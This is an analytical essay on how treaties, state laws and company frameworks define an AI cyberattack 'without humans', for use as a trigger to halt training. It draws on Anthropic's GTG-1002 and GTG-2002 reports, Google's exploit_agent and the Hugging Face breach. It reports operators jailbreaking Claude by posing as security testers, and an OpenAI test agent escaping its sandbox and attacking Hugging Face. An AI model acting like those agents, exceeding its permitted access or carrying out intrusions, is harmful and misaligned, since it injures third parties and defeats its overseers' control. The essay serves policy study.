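# How much human direction disqualifies an AI-run intrusion from counting as autonomous

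## What an autonomous-attack trigger is, and why "without humans" needs a definition

An autonomous-attack trigger is a clause in a law, treaty or company policy that halts the training of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) once AI has carried out a cyberattack without humans, or has shown in a test that it could. Such a clause lets people who would not stop AI development today agree in advance on when they would. The words "without humans" need a definition. Between November 2025 and November 2026, three organisations each announced the first AI attack with no people involved, or hardly any, but they were describing three different things.

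Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, used Anthropic's Claude models against roughly 30 organisations. The company believed this to be the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". "Largely" and "at scale" both limit the claim, and Anthropic added in the same sentence that human operators selected the targets. It also wrote that Claude sometimes invented its results, and called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* described the campaign as an attack "without significant human intervention", but that phrase doesn't specify which interventions are significant.

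The next candidate is a breach that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls the intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". At that point the company did not know which model had powered the attack. Its staff had reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 actions on their own systems, and such a log cannot show what, if anything, a person was doing on the attacker's side. On 21 July, OpenAI said that the agent was its own and had attacked Hugging Face during a security test, according to Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026). A week later, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) called the breach "the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack" and stated that no human had directed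 it.

Google did not seem to agree. On 8 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's admission, its Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, said it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. Google may have judged the Hugging Face breach less than fully autonomous. A simpler explanation is that it did not count the breach, because the group's reports cover adversaries' misuse of AI and OpenAI's agent was not an adversary's tool. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* quoted a passage from the September report that described attackers' systems as "highly autonomous" and able to make decisions with no need for human oversight. That description fell short of a first only because it said "highly" rather than "fully"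 autonomous.

On 16 November Google announced that Russian-speaking hackers had used a system it named exploit_agent, which compares software before and after a security patch, works out what the patch fixed, and attacks machines that have not yet installed it. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described an attack with no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". Kelli Vanderlee, a co-author of the Google report, made a narrower claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). She said this was the first case Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the exploit code, and using it to get in. Her statement does not cover what happened after entry. Somebody had also set the system up, since its configuration file contains a Russian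 comment showing where to enter the access keys for the AI models.

All three claims can be true. Anthropic reported the first large campaign in which AI did most of the work, the Cloud Security Alliance reported the first attack that nobody had directed, and Google reported the first attacker to automate the path from flaw to entry. But if a treaty had required training to halt at "the first autonomous cyberattack", the halt would have begun in November 2025, July 2026 or November 2026, depending on whose usage the drafters had in mind, or not at all on a strict enough reading.

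### Capability triggers and event triggers

A capability trigger is set off by a test result. An evaluator builds a practice network, sets a model to break into it without help, and records how far the model gets. If the model completes the attack, training stops at that developer or at every developer, depending on the clause. Alaga and Schuett proposed a related scheme in 2023, "coordinated pausing", in which AI developers pause based on evaluation results. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites it in arguing for a conditional safety treaty.

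An event trigger fires on something that has already happened. A victim, a security company or an AI developer discovers an intrusion. Investigators work out what the AI did and what people did, and some institution then has to rule that the clause applies.

The capability trigger has the advantage of firing before anyone is harmed. It also makes "without humans" much easier to establish, because the evaluator controls how much help the model gets and can give it none. Its weakness is that a model that can break into a practice network may not be able to break into a defended company. The result also depends on the quality of the evaluator's tools and how hard the evaluator tries, and a developer testing its own model has a motive not to try very hard.

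Those objections don't apply to an event trigger, since nobody can argue that the model was incapable of an attack that took place. The difficulty is getting evidence of what the humans did. Anthropic could see only the use of its own model, Hugging Face could see only its own logs, and Google drew its conclusions from a server that the hackers had left exposed. Only the operator (the person or group that set the AI to work) always knows what the humans did, and operators are mostly criminals or intelligence services. OpenAI's admission is the exception, but OpenAI had not meant to attack anyone.

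An event trigger also lets one attacker's actions halt every developer's training. According to Riley's article, exploit_agent used several frontier models and others that the hackers ran themselves. A halt would therefore stop developers whose models weren't involved, while the attackers could keep using the models they already had. The purpose of a halt is to prevent the next, stronger model, so this objection isn't decisive, but stopping uninvolved developers does make a false alarm more harmful.

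Both kinds of trigger might have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because it began as a test of what OpenAI's models could do and ended as an intrusion into another company's live systems.

As of early December 2026, no law or treaty requires AI training to stop if an AI carries out a cyberattack without humans, or if a test shows that one could. Google's November announcement did not legally restrict anyone's training runs. The closest existing measure is the voluntary framework in which a developer sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these frameworks as setting thresholds that trigger "additional scrutiny and/or safeguards", both of which a company can add while it continues training.

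Proposed treaties go further, though they do not make an autonomous attack the trigger for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists wide-scale cyberattacks by malicious actors among the risks that might justify slowing or stopping AI progress, perhaps for decades, but its argument does not require an attack to happen first. The conditional treaty comes closer to a trigger. The states that joined would be responsible for enforcing it, "including pausing model development where required", according to an online summary, *New AI safety treaty paper out*. An autonomous-attack trigger could specify when a pause is required, but its drafters will need more precise terms than the announcements of 2025 and 2026 supply.

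### Intrusions, agents and the loop

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system and what follows inside it. It usually has four stages. In reconnaissance, attackers map the target's systems and look for weaknesses. In exploitation, they use a weakness to get in, often with purpose-written code called an exploit. They then move through the network, collecting passwords and keys that open further machines. Finally, they steal data by copying it out. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 adds a phase before reconnaissance, in which somebody specifies a target, and another after the theft, in which somebody may hand the access on to another team. The meaning of "end to end" therefore depends on which phases are included. Vanderlee's description of exploit_agent stops at entry. Hugging Face's disclosure runs from entry to movement across several internal clusters of machines. Anthropic's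 account starts earlier than either, with a human choosing whom to attack.

The software that does this work is an AI agent, a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. An agent enters commands itself and reacts to the results, whereas a chatbot that explains how to break into a server leaves a person to type them. This is how the attack on Hugging Face could run to many thousands of actions over a weekend. Attackers often run several agents together, with one model dividing up the job and others doing the parts.

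The debate over autonomous weapons uses three terms for a person's place in that cycle. A human is *in* the loop if the system has to wait for that person's decision before it acts. A human is *on* the loop if they watch and can step in, but the system carries on unless told to stop. A human is *out* of the loop if they neither make those decisions nor watch over the system.

Companies that report attacks do not keep to these meanings. Anthropic wrote that humans "remained very much in the loop" in an earlier case, from June 2025, and contrasted that case with GTG-1002. But the GTG-1002 operators still had to approve certain steps before Claude took them, so they were also in the loop by the standard meaning. Anthropic seems to have meant that people stepped in less often in GTG-1002. Google was closer to the standard meaning when it wrote that exploit_agent ran without a human in the loop,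 because once the system found a flaw it could attack without asking anyone.

People can also take part in one stage of an intrusion but not the next. Google's September report described the theft of thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems before assembling the AI agents, which then fixed their own technical problems without an operator. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) described the activity in that report as agents coordinating parts of an attack "under human direction". Both descriptions are fair because they concern different stages of the same kind of operation.

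People can be "out of the loop" and still have helped cause an attack. Someone wrote exploit_agent, or at least installed it and paid for the models. Even the attack on Hugging Face, which no human directed, began when people at OpenAI started a test. If "without humans" meant that no person had any part in causing the attack, no attack so far would qualify, and it is hard to imagine one that would. "Without humans" therefore has to mean that people were missing from a particular part of the attack, and a drafter has to specify which part.

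### Too loose and too strict

If the definition of an autonomous attack is too loose, ordinary crime will halt training. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, told The Hacker News that one can now assume "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). A clause that fired on any attack "using AI", or on any attack with one automated stage, would have fired already and would fire again every week. In the autumn of 2026, hackers were using freely available agent frameworks for single steps of live intrusions, including one against a US aerospace organisation.

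Failed attempts raise the same problem. Otto reported that hundreds of supposed exploits, most of them broken and probably AI-written, appeared within days after the vendors of two pieces of web software patched flaws on 21 October. If an unattended agent runs one of these against a server and it fails, a loosely worded clause might still count the attempt as an autonomous attack. Governments would not keep a global halt in place for long on such grounds. They would more likely repeal the clause or learn to ignore it, leaving it useless in a serious case.

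If the definition is too strict, one human click keeps the trigger from ever firing. Suppose the clause requires that no person took any part once the attack had begun. GTG-1002 would not count, because operators approved some steps. Neither would any later campaign, however capable the AI, if its operator added a confirmation button and pressed it every time. Pressing the button takes a second or two and changes nothing for the victim, but it would let the attackers decide whether the halt took effect. An overly strict definition is also harder to notice than an overly loose one, because developers complain when a trigger stops them too often, but when it never fires, it looks as though no autonomous attack has happened yet.

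The one-click problem is worst for event triggers, because an evaluator running a capability test can remove the button. But a capability test can also be too strict. If passing requires a model to do everything alone, including renting its own servers, the test will fail a model that can ruin a hospital's network once someone gives it an account.

The definition "an attack by AI in which no human gave approval" makes both mistakes. It includes a crude script that asks a language model to guess passwords and runs overnight, but excludes a state campaign against thirty organisations with one inattentive supervisor. Allowing more or less human involvement would not fix the definition, because human approval is the wrong thing to measure.

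It is not obvious what a definition of "without humans" should measure, and the four main candidates can lead to different conclusions about the same attack. The first is approval checkpoints, where the AI stops and cannot go on until a human says yes. The second is target selection, meaning who decided which organisation or system to attack. The third is the automated share, the fraction of the intrusion that the AI carried out. The fourth is recovery, meaning whether the AI or a person got the intrusion going again after an error, a dead end or a defender's countermeasure.

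## How existing laws, company frameworks and red lines describe the missing human

Chinese and Western scientists described an autonomous cyberattack at a meeting in 2024, the largest AI developers have done so in their safety frameworks, and legislators in California and New York have written versions into law. A treaty drafter would naturally borrow from these texts, but few of them specify what a person must not have done for an attack to count as autonomous. A person can start an attack, choose its target, approve its steps, supervise it as it runs, or correct it when it goes wrong. No text rules out all five, and two companies' thresholds don't rule out any of them.

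### The Beijing red line

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of senior AI scientists from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on a list of things no AI system should be able to do. One item, quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, rules out any system that can "autonomously execute cyber attacks" causing serious financial losses or comparable harm.

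The only word about human involvement in the cyberattack red line of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* is "autonomously". It modifies "execute", so a system could presumably cross the line even if a person started the attack and picked the victim. It is unclear whether the system would still cross it if a person approved a step along the way. The statement is more careful about replication and self-improvement, where it rules out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Read literally, the "and" means that a system crosses the line if it needs a person's approval but not their help. If the cyberattack red line used the same words, an operator could not avoid crossing it just by adding a confirmation button.

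The Beijing line concerns a capability but defines it partly by the losses an attack causes, which makes it awkward to test. Nobody loses money on a practice network, so an evaluator would have to estimate what the same attack would have cost a real company. The scientists also set no standard for how well defended the target must be, so a model that could empty the accounts of a poorly defended small business might cross the line, depending on what counts as a serious loss.

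Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, reported "remarkable agreement" on the red lines. Agreement may have come more easily because nobody had to define "autonomously". That gap matters more under a later IDAIS statement, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines like the Beijing ones. A developer could meet this requirement by reading "autonomously" narrowly, arguing, for instance, that its model is not autonomous because somebody always has to give it a goal.

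### Company thresholds

According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members' frameworks are converging on two cyber thresholds. The first is AI that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second is AI that can "autonomously execute end-to-end cyberattacks without human intervention". But a page later, the Forum describes the second threshold as "fully, or mostly, automated cyberattacks with minimal human intervention". An attack in which the operator stepped in twice would fit only the later description.

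As of January 2026, the companies' wording varied even more. Of the six companies the Forum compares, only OpenAI used the phrase "without human intervention", and it applied the phrase to finding flaws and writing exploits, which are only part of an attack.

One of OpenAI's two levels was "High", which a model reached if it removed the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". (A hardened target is one that someone has deliberately secured.) This wording excludes a person who does the work of the attack, but not one who approves or watches it.

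A model could reach "Critical", the higher level, in two ways. The first was to find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits "in many hardened real world critical systems without human intervention". The second was to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal". The second sets the strictest limit on human involvement in any of the company texts. A person may start the attack by stating the goal, but the model must make the plan and nobody may correct it afterwards. OpenAI did not specify whether the person may name the victim in the goal. If so, a model can still qualify when a person chooses the target.

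Meta's first cyber threshold was "Automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment". Its example was a fully patched network with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The Forum classifies this as an outcome threshold because Meta described a scenario, while the other companies described a skill. But the threshold can be met without the scenario having happened, so it would still work as a capability trigger in a treaty.

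Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds that a model could meet even if humans ran the attack. Anthropic's was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, so a model that only made human hackers much better would meet it. Google DeepMind's was "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale, where uplift means the extra help an attacker gets from AI. There is a good case for this approach, because a company deciding when to add safeguards cares about how much damage its model makes possible, and a skilled gang with a very good assistant may do more damage than an unattended agent. A treaty drafter could also drop "without humans", but the clause would then depend entirely on how much harm AI had added, which is at least as hard to measure as how much of the work a person did.

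The companies' requirements about targets are also weaker than they look. The Forum acknowledges limited consensus on what counts as a security "best practice" and notes that practice networks contain no defenders. Passing a test on one of these networks therefore shows little about whether a model could continue after a security team detected and removed it, which is when a human operator would be most likely to step in.

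Another weakness is that each company can rewrite its own threshold and the consequences of crossing it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they came near certain red lines.

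### Two state laws and a federal bill

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to plan for "catastrophic risk". This includes the risk of a frontier model carrying out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The risk counts as catastrophic only if the model could also contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

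This part of the law applies only if all three kinds of human involvement listed in that phrase are missing. So it would not cover an attack in which a criminal watched attentively while his agent did two billion dollars' worth of damage. The legislators were probably thinking of harm with no human culprit, since prosecutors can already charge a hacker who uses AI. That makes sense for a law about developers' duties, but if a treaty copied the phrase, attackers could avoid a halt by watching their agents closely.

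The legislators did not define "meaningful" or specify whose oversight counts. The attacker's presumably does, but a developer's staff may also be watching for misuse of the model, and it is unclear whether an attack they saw and failed to stop would qualify. The word "human" may matter as much as "meaningful". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. A company could therefore monitor its models extensively without any human oversight.

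SB 53 also has an exception that would not work in a treaty. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill does not count "lawful activity of the federal government" as catastrophic risk. A lawful operation by an American intelligence agency's unattended hacking agent would therefore not count, however much damage it did. If a treaty gave every state the same exception, the attackers most likely to use such agents would be exempt.

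SB 53 requires a developer to report a serious incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But KQED found that OpenAI did not have to report even its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Nobody had to decide whether the human oversight had been meaningful, because the attack did too little damage to trigger the reporting duty.

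In the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, an AI model had to act "with no meaningful human intervention" and do something that would be a crime if a human did it. The harm had to reach 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. Under this wording, a person who only watches makes no difference, so New York's definition would cover a criminal who escapes California's by watching the model without intervening. That difference may not last, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

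*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the federal bill from Sanders and Casar of September 2026, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or AI that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Neither definition mentions cyberattacks. The bill would also outlaw systems with certain dangerous abilities, and the example Senator Sanders's office gave was ignoring shutdown commands, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* explains that the bill would immediately pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has written safety rules. Because this pause doesn't depend on a trigger, the bill had no need to define an attack without humans.

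### Agents that need no continuous oversight

In March 2026 a group of researchers defined the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, a stronger kind of attacker than most of these texts address. Such an agent can plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks, over weeks or months, "without continuous human oversight". An agent could still meet that last condition if an operator looked in every morning, approved the day's plan and fixed whatever had gone wrong overnight, because the oversight would not be continuous.

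The researchers also gave a longer definition that is stricter about human involvement, requiring that the agent be able to start and sustain an operation without human supervision. They still expected that people directing such an agent might set up its servers or restore it after a defender shut it down. This is consistent with the definition, which concerns what the agent is able to do alone, because an operator may choose to help an agent that doesn't need it.

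To meet this definition, an agent must match about ten experienced hackers working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million. It must also be able to find its own money and computing power and avoid being shut down. Breaking into one company over a weekend, with nobody watching, would not show that an agent can do all this.

The table compares the texts. The company thresholds date from January 2026, and the New York wording is that of June 2025.

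| Text | Words about people | What a person may not do | Capability or event | How hard the target, or how great the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | "autonomously" | Carry out the attack; approving and correcting are unclear | Capability | Any target; serious financial loss or equivalent |
| OpenAI, High | "automating end-to-end" | Carry out the attack | Capability | "Reasonably hardened" |
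| OpenAI, Critical (exploits) | "without human intervention" | Approve or correct | Capability | Many hardened critical systems |
| OpenAI, Critical (whole attacks) | "given only a high level desired goal" | Plan or correct; choosing the target is unclear | Capability | Hardened |
| Google DeepMind | None | Nothing ruled out | Capability | Any target; harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | "automated end-to-end" | Carry out the attack | Capability | Corporate network that follows best practice |
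| Anthropic | "enhance or automate" | Nothing ruled out | Capability | No standard for the target; sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| California, SB 53 | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Supervise, correct or (probably) approve, in a meaningful way | Event, or the risk of one | Any target; over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion |
| New York, RAISE Act | "no meaningful human intervention" | Correct or (probably) approve, in a meaningful way | Event, or the risk of one | Any target; 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion |
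| Highly autonomous cyber-capable agent | "without continuous human oversight" | Supervise without a break | Capability | Well-defended networks, over weeks or months |

Some companies measure the strength of the target's defences, while the two states measure the damage, so an attack can meet one standard without meeting the other. An agent that shut down a poorly protected group of hospitals might cause enough deaths to meet both states' thresholds without showing that it could get into Meta's well-patched corporate network. An agent that broke into a well-guarded bank and took almost nothing would show that it could beat strong defences, but it wouldn't cause the damage that either state requires.

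### One attack and four phrases

Suppose a criminal gives an AI agent a single instruction, to get a freight company's payroll records. The agent maps the company's systems, finds a way in and spends the night looking for the records. At four in the morning the company's security staff notice something odd and close the account the agent is using. The agent tries other routes for an hour and then stops. At eight the criminal wakes, sees it has stopped, and restarts it with the same instruction. By noon it has got back in and copied the records out. The criminal writes the ransom note himself. A screen on his desk showed every action the agent took, next to a stop button, but he was asleep for most of them and couldn't have followed the rest.

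Whether this attack was "end to end" depends on whether it ended with the theft or the ransom note. The agent did everything from the first look at the network through the theft, but a person wrote the note, which was part of the attack if the crime was extortion. Meta's word "compromise" supports calling the attack end to end, since the network was compromised long before anybody demanded money. OpenAI's "cyber operations" could easily include the demand.

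The criminal seems to have given "only a high level desired goal", since he suggested no method and the restart added no information. But he did name the company. "Get this firm's payroll records" is a fairly specific goal, and a strict reader might count only something like "make money" as high-level, which leaves the agent to choose the victim.

The attack clearly does not meet the standard "without human intervention", because the agent had stopped and would have stayed stopped if a person had not restarted it. The restart took one click and no skill, but the phrase covers any intervention, from a single click to an hour of expert help. A drafter who thinks the click shouldn't matter would need to use different wording.

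"No meaningful oversight" is the hardest of the four to apply. Nobody was really overseeing the agent, because the man who could stop it was in bed. But California's full phrase also includes intervention, so lawyers would argue about whether the restart was meaningful. It was if "meaningful" means that an act made a difference, since the click was decisive for the freight company, but not if it means that somebody thought about the act, since the criminal hardly did.

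Now suppose the agent never gets stuck, and a skilled hacker reads each action all night, ready to stop it, but never needs to. The freight company loses the same records as before. The attack meets the "without human intervention" test because nobody intervened, but it doesn't meet the "no meaningful oversight" test because the hacker was watching.

The company phrases were all written for capabilities, so under them it matters whether the agent needed the criminal's help. An evaluator could test this by running the attack again on a copy of the network, with a timer that restarts the agent whenever it stops. If the agent gets the records, the software around it could have replaced the criminal, and the evaluator could reasonably conclude that the agent can do the job without him, even though he took part in the real attack. For an event trigger, an operator's help is part of the event whether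 or not the agent needed it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

No court has yet had to interpret the phrase in SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' intrusions that summer, but the cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two other laws, the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. Neither depends on the phrase, and the complaint's opening account of the attack does not use it. The state could still bring in SB 53 through the unfair competition statute, which allows it to build a case on breaches of other laws.

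Public nuisance law fits the case better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. To get that order, he has to prove what OpenAI's people did and failed to do, but he does not have to prove a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

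The complaint treats the attack as both autonomous and the company's doing. Bonta's lawyers describe hundreds of agents acting together for about two and a half days, while OpenAI, by its own account, did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it. The lawyers also dismiss talk of "rogue" AI and call the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, they say, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight". If the allegations are right, the lack of oversight is both the company's fault and the best evidence that no human was directing the attack. A drafter can therefore call an attack autonomous without excusing the people behind it.

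The complaint also suggests how much SB 53's high threshold for harm leaves out. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under the reporting duty KQED describes, OpenAI would have had to report only the incidents that hurt someone or caused catastrophic harm, whether or not a human was watching.

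## The campaigns reported in 2025: what people did and what the AI did

In 2025 Anthropic reported two hacking campaigns, which it called GTG-2002 and GTG-1002, in which Claude did much of the work. It presented GTG-2002 as directed by humans and GTG-1002 as running mostly without them. But by Anthropic's own accounts, the source of almost everything the public knows about either campaign, GTG-2002 left more to the AI in some respects.

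### GTG-2002: one criminal and a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and extort its owners. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of using the usual ransomware method of locking victims' files, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more.

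The criminal wrote an instruction file that guided Claude Code in every session. It contained a cover story about authorised security testing, a set of preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. The criminal also gave orders as the work went on. Anthropic's simulated summary of one session includes requests to repair attack tools, locate financial systems and obtain citizens' records. These requests suggest that the criminal assigned one task at a time and checked the result before choosing the next.

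Claude did most of the jobs. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped the criminal break in and collect passwords, wrote malware, and copied and sorted the stolen data. It then read the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. According to Anthropic, the instruction file was only a guide, and Claude itself decided how best to get into a network, which data to take and how to frame the threats.

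Anthropic changed how it described the human's role in the campaign it reported in August 2025. That month Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. By November, when Anthropic could compare that campaign with GTG-1002, it was stressing how closely people had directed the earlier one. Both descriptions could be right if Claude carried out every stage and a person told it when to start each one. But the August report does not give the number of orders or how long Claude worked between them, so nobody outside the company can tell how closely the person directed it.

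The simulated session summary also says that the criminal had "disabled confirmations", presumably the prompts where Claude Code asks permission before acting. If the real sessions were like this, the criminal gave orders throughout but approved very few individual steps. A definition based only on missing approvals might therefore count GTG-2002 as autonomous, although Anthropic uses it as the example of an attack with humans in charge.

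### GTG-1002, phase by phase

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* reports four.

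Before the campaign could start, people had to build a framework, the software around the model that divided an attack into small jobs, passed them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. They also connected Claude to ordinary open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Klein said building the framework was the hardest part and took the most human work, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. After that, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

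Anthropic divides what followed into six phases. In the first, a person specified the target. To get Claude to cooperate, the operators posed as employees of cybersecurity firms carrying out defensive tests. Claude did very little in this phase.

The second phase was reconnaissance. Claude mapped the systems of several targets at once, listed the services running on them and looked for weaknesses, all without human guidance. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude then sent its findings to a person, who had to review them before Claude moved on to testing the target's defences.

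In the third phase Claude looked for a usable flaw, wrote an exploit for it, checked that the exploit got a response and produced a report. A person read the report and authorised using the exploit to get a foothold in the network. This approval came fairly late, since Claude had already tested the exploit.

In the fourth phase, Claude moved through the network by collecting passwords and certificates, trying them on other machines and working out what each one gave access to. Anthropic gives two slightly different accounts of what people did. In its overview, they authorised the use of stolen credentials to move through the network. In its description of the phase itself, they reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems". If the second account is right, Claude could presumably enter an ordinary machine without asking anyone.

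In the fifth phase, which Anthropic considers the most autonomous, Claude searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by their intelligence value. A human operator then approved the final list of what to take. But in Anthropic's example, Claude downloads the complete results to a "local system" before the operator sees anything. If that system belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim's network, and the operator was only choosing what to keep.

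In the sixth phase, Claude kept records of the stolen credentials, the systems it had found and the progress of the attack, so that another operator could take over or resume after a break. Anthropic has evidence that people then passed the access on to other teams for longer-term spying.

Anthropic timed two parts of this work. In the first example, from the initial scan to the first exploration of the victim's internal network, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and analysing a database, and the operator worked for five to twenty minutes. In both, the operator read Claude's findings and recommendations, then approved the next step. Anthropic presents these as examples and does not specify how typical they were. The times do not include the work people did to build the framework.

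According to the report, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the campaign as a whole, and humans contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. On its shorter summary page, Anthropic wrote that people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". "Campaign" here probably means the attack on a single target, because the full report describes operators starting campaigns by entering a target. If all 30 attacks had run to the end, people would have made 120 to 180 such decisions. Most of the attacks failed, so the real number was probably lower.

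Four to six decisions is not many for an attack on a large company, but they were important. In GTG-1002, people chose the victim and decided whether to break in and what to take. In GTG-2002, by Anthropic's account, Claude decided which data to steal and helped set the price for keeping it secret. Anthropic considers GTG-1002 more autonomous because people were involved much less often, but it seems to have left fewer of the big decisions to the AI.

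### How Anthropic arrived at the split

Anthropic inferred the division of labour between the operators and Claude from usage records, citing the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. The summary page originally said thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day. Far more data was also going into Claude than text was coming out. Anthropic took this to mean that Claude was analysing stolen material itself, since a model explaining things to a human reader would have written more.

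The speed is good evidence that nobody was typing the requests, but weaker evidence about who made the decisions. An ordinary script can send several requests per second in an order that a programmer fixed weeks earlier, and part of the framework seems to have worked this way. Anthropic distinguishes between Claude, which performed specific technical actions, and the "orchestration logic", which kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Some of what looks like the AI's work may therefore have been done by conventional software following a human plan.

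Anthropic also couldn't see work that didn't pass through Claude. The operators may have spent days discussing targets, reading stolen files or fixing their servers, and none of it would have appeared in the company's records. The human share of 10 to 20 percent must therefore be partly a guess. The report says its analysis "confirms" the AI's share but calls the human share "estimated", although each share is simply 100 percent minus the other.

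Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, gave a little more detail under oath on 17 December 2025. According to the transcript, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said that Claude had automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks, and that people reviewed Claude's output and directed it in the rest. His "preliminary estimate" was that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. His prepared statement gives the percentage as a share of tasks, the summary page as a share of the campaign, and the report as a share of tactical operations, so the figures may not measure the same thing.

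Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. He mentioned this as a sign that the hackers were Chinese, but it also suggests that the campaign needed them, however little they did during those hours. Agents that needed nobody could have worked through the night. Perhaps Claude reached a checkpoint each evening and waited, or perhaps nobody was there to start a new job.

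### What the critics doubted

Many security researchers criticised the November report, most often because they could not check it. Such reports usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that help other organisations find out whether the same attackers have targeted them. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published none. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist writing as djnn, who complained that little of the report was verifiable and that it did not even name the tools the attackers had used. The article contrasts it with an October 2025 report by the security company Volexity, which included indicators for a suspected Chinese group that used language models.

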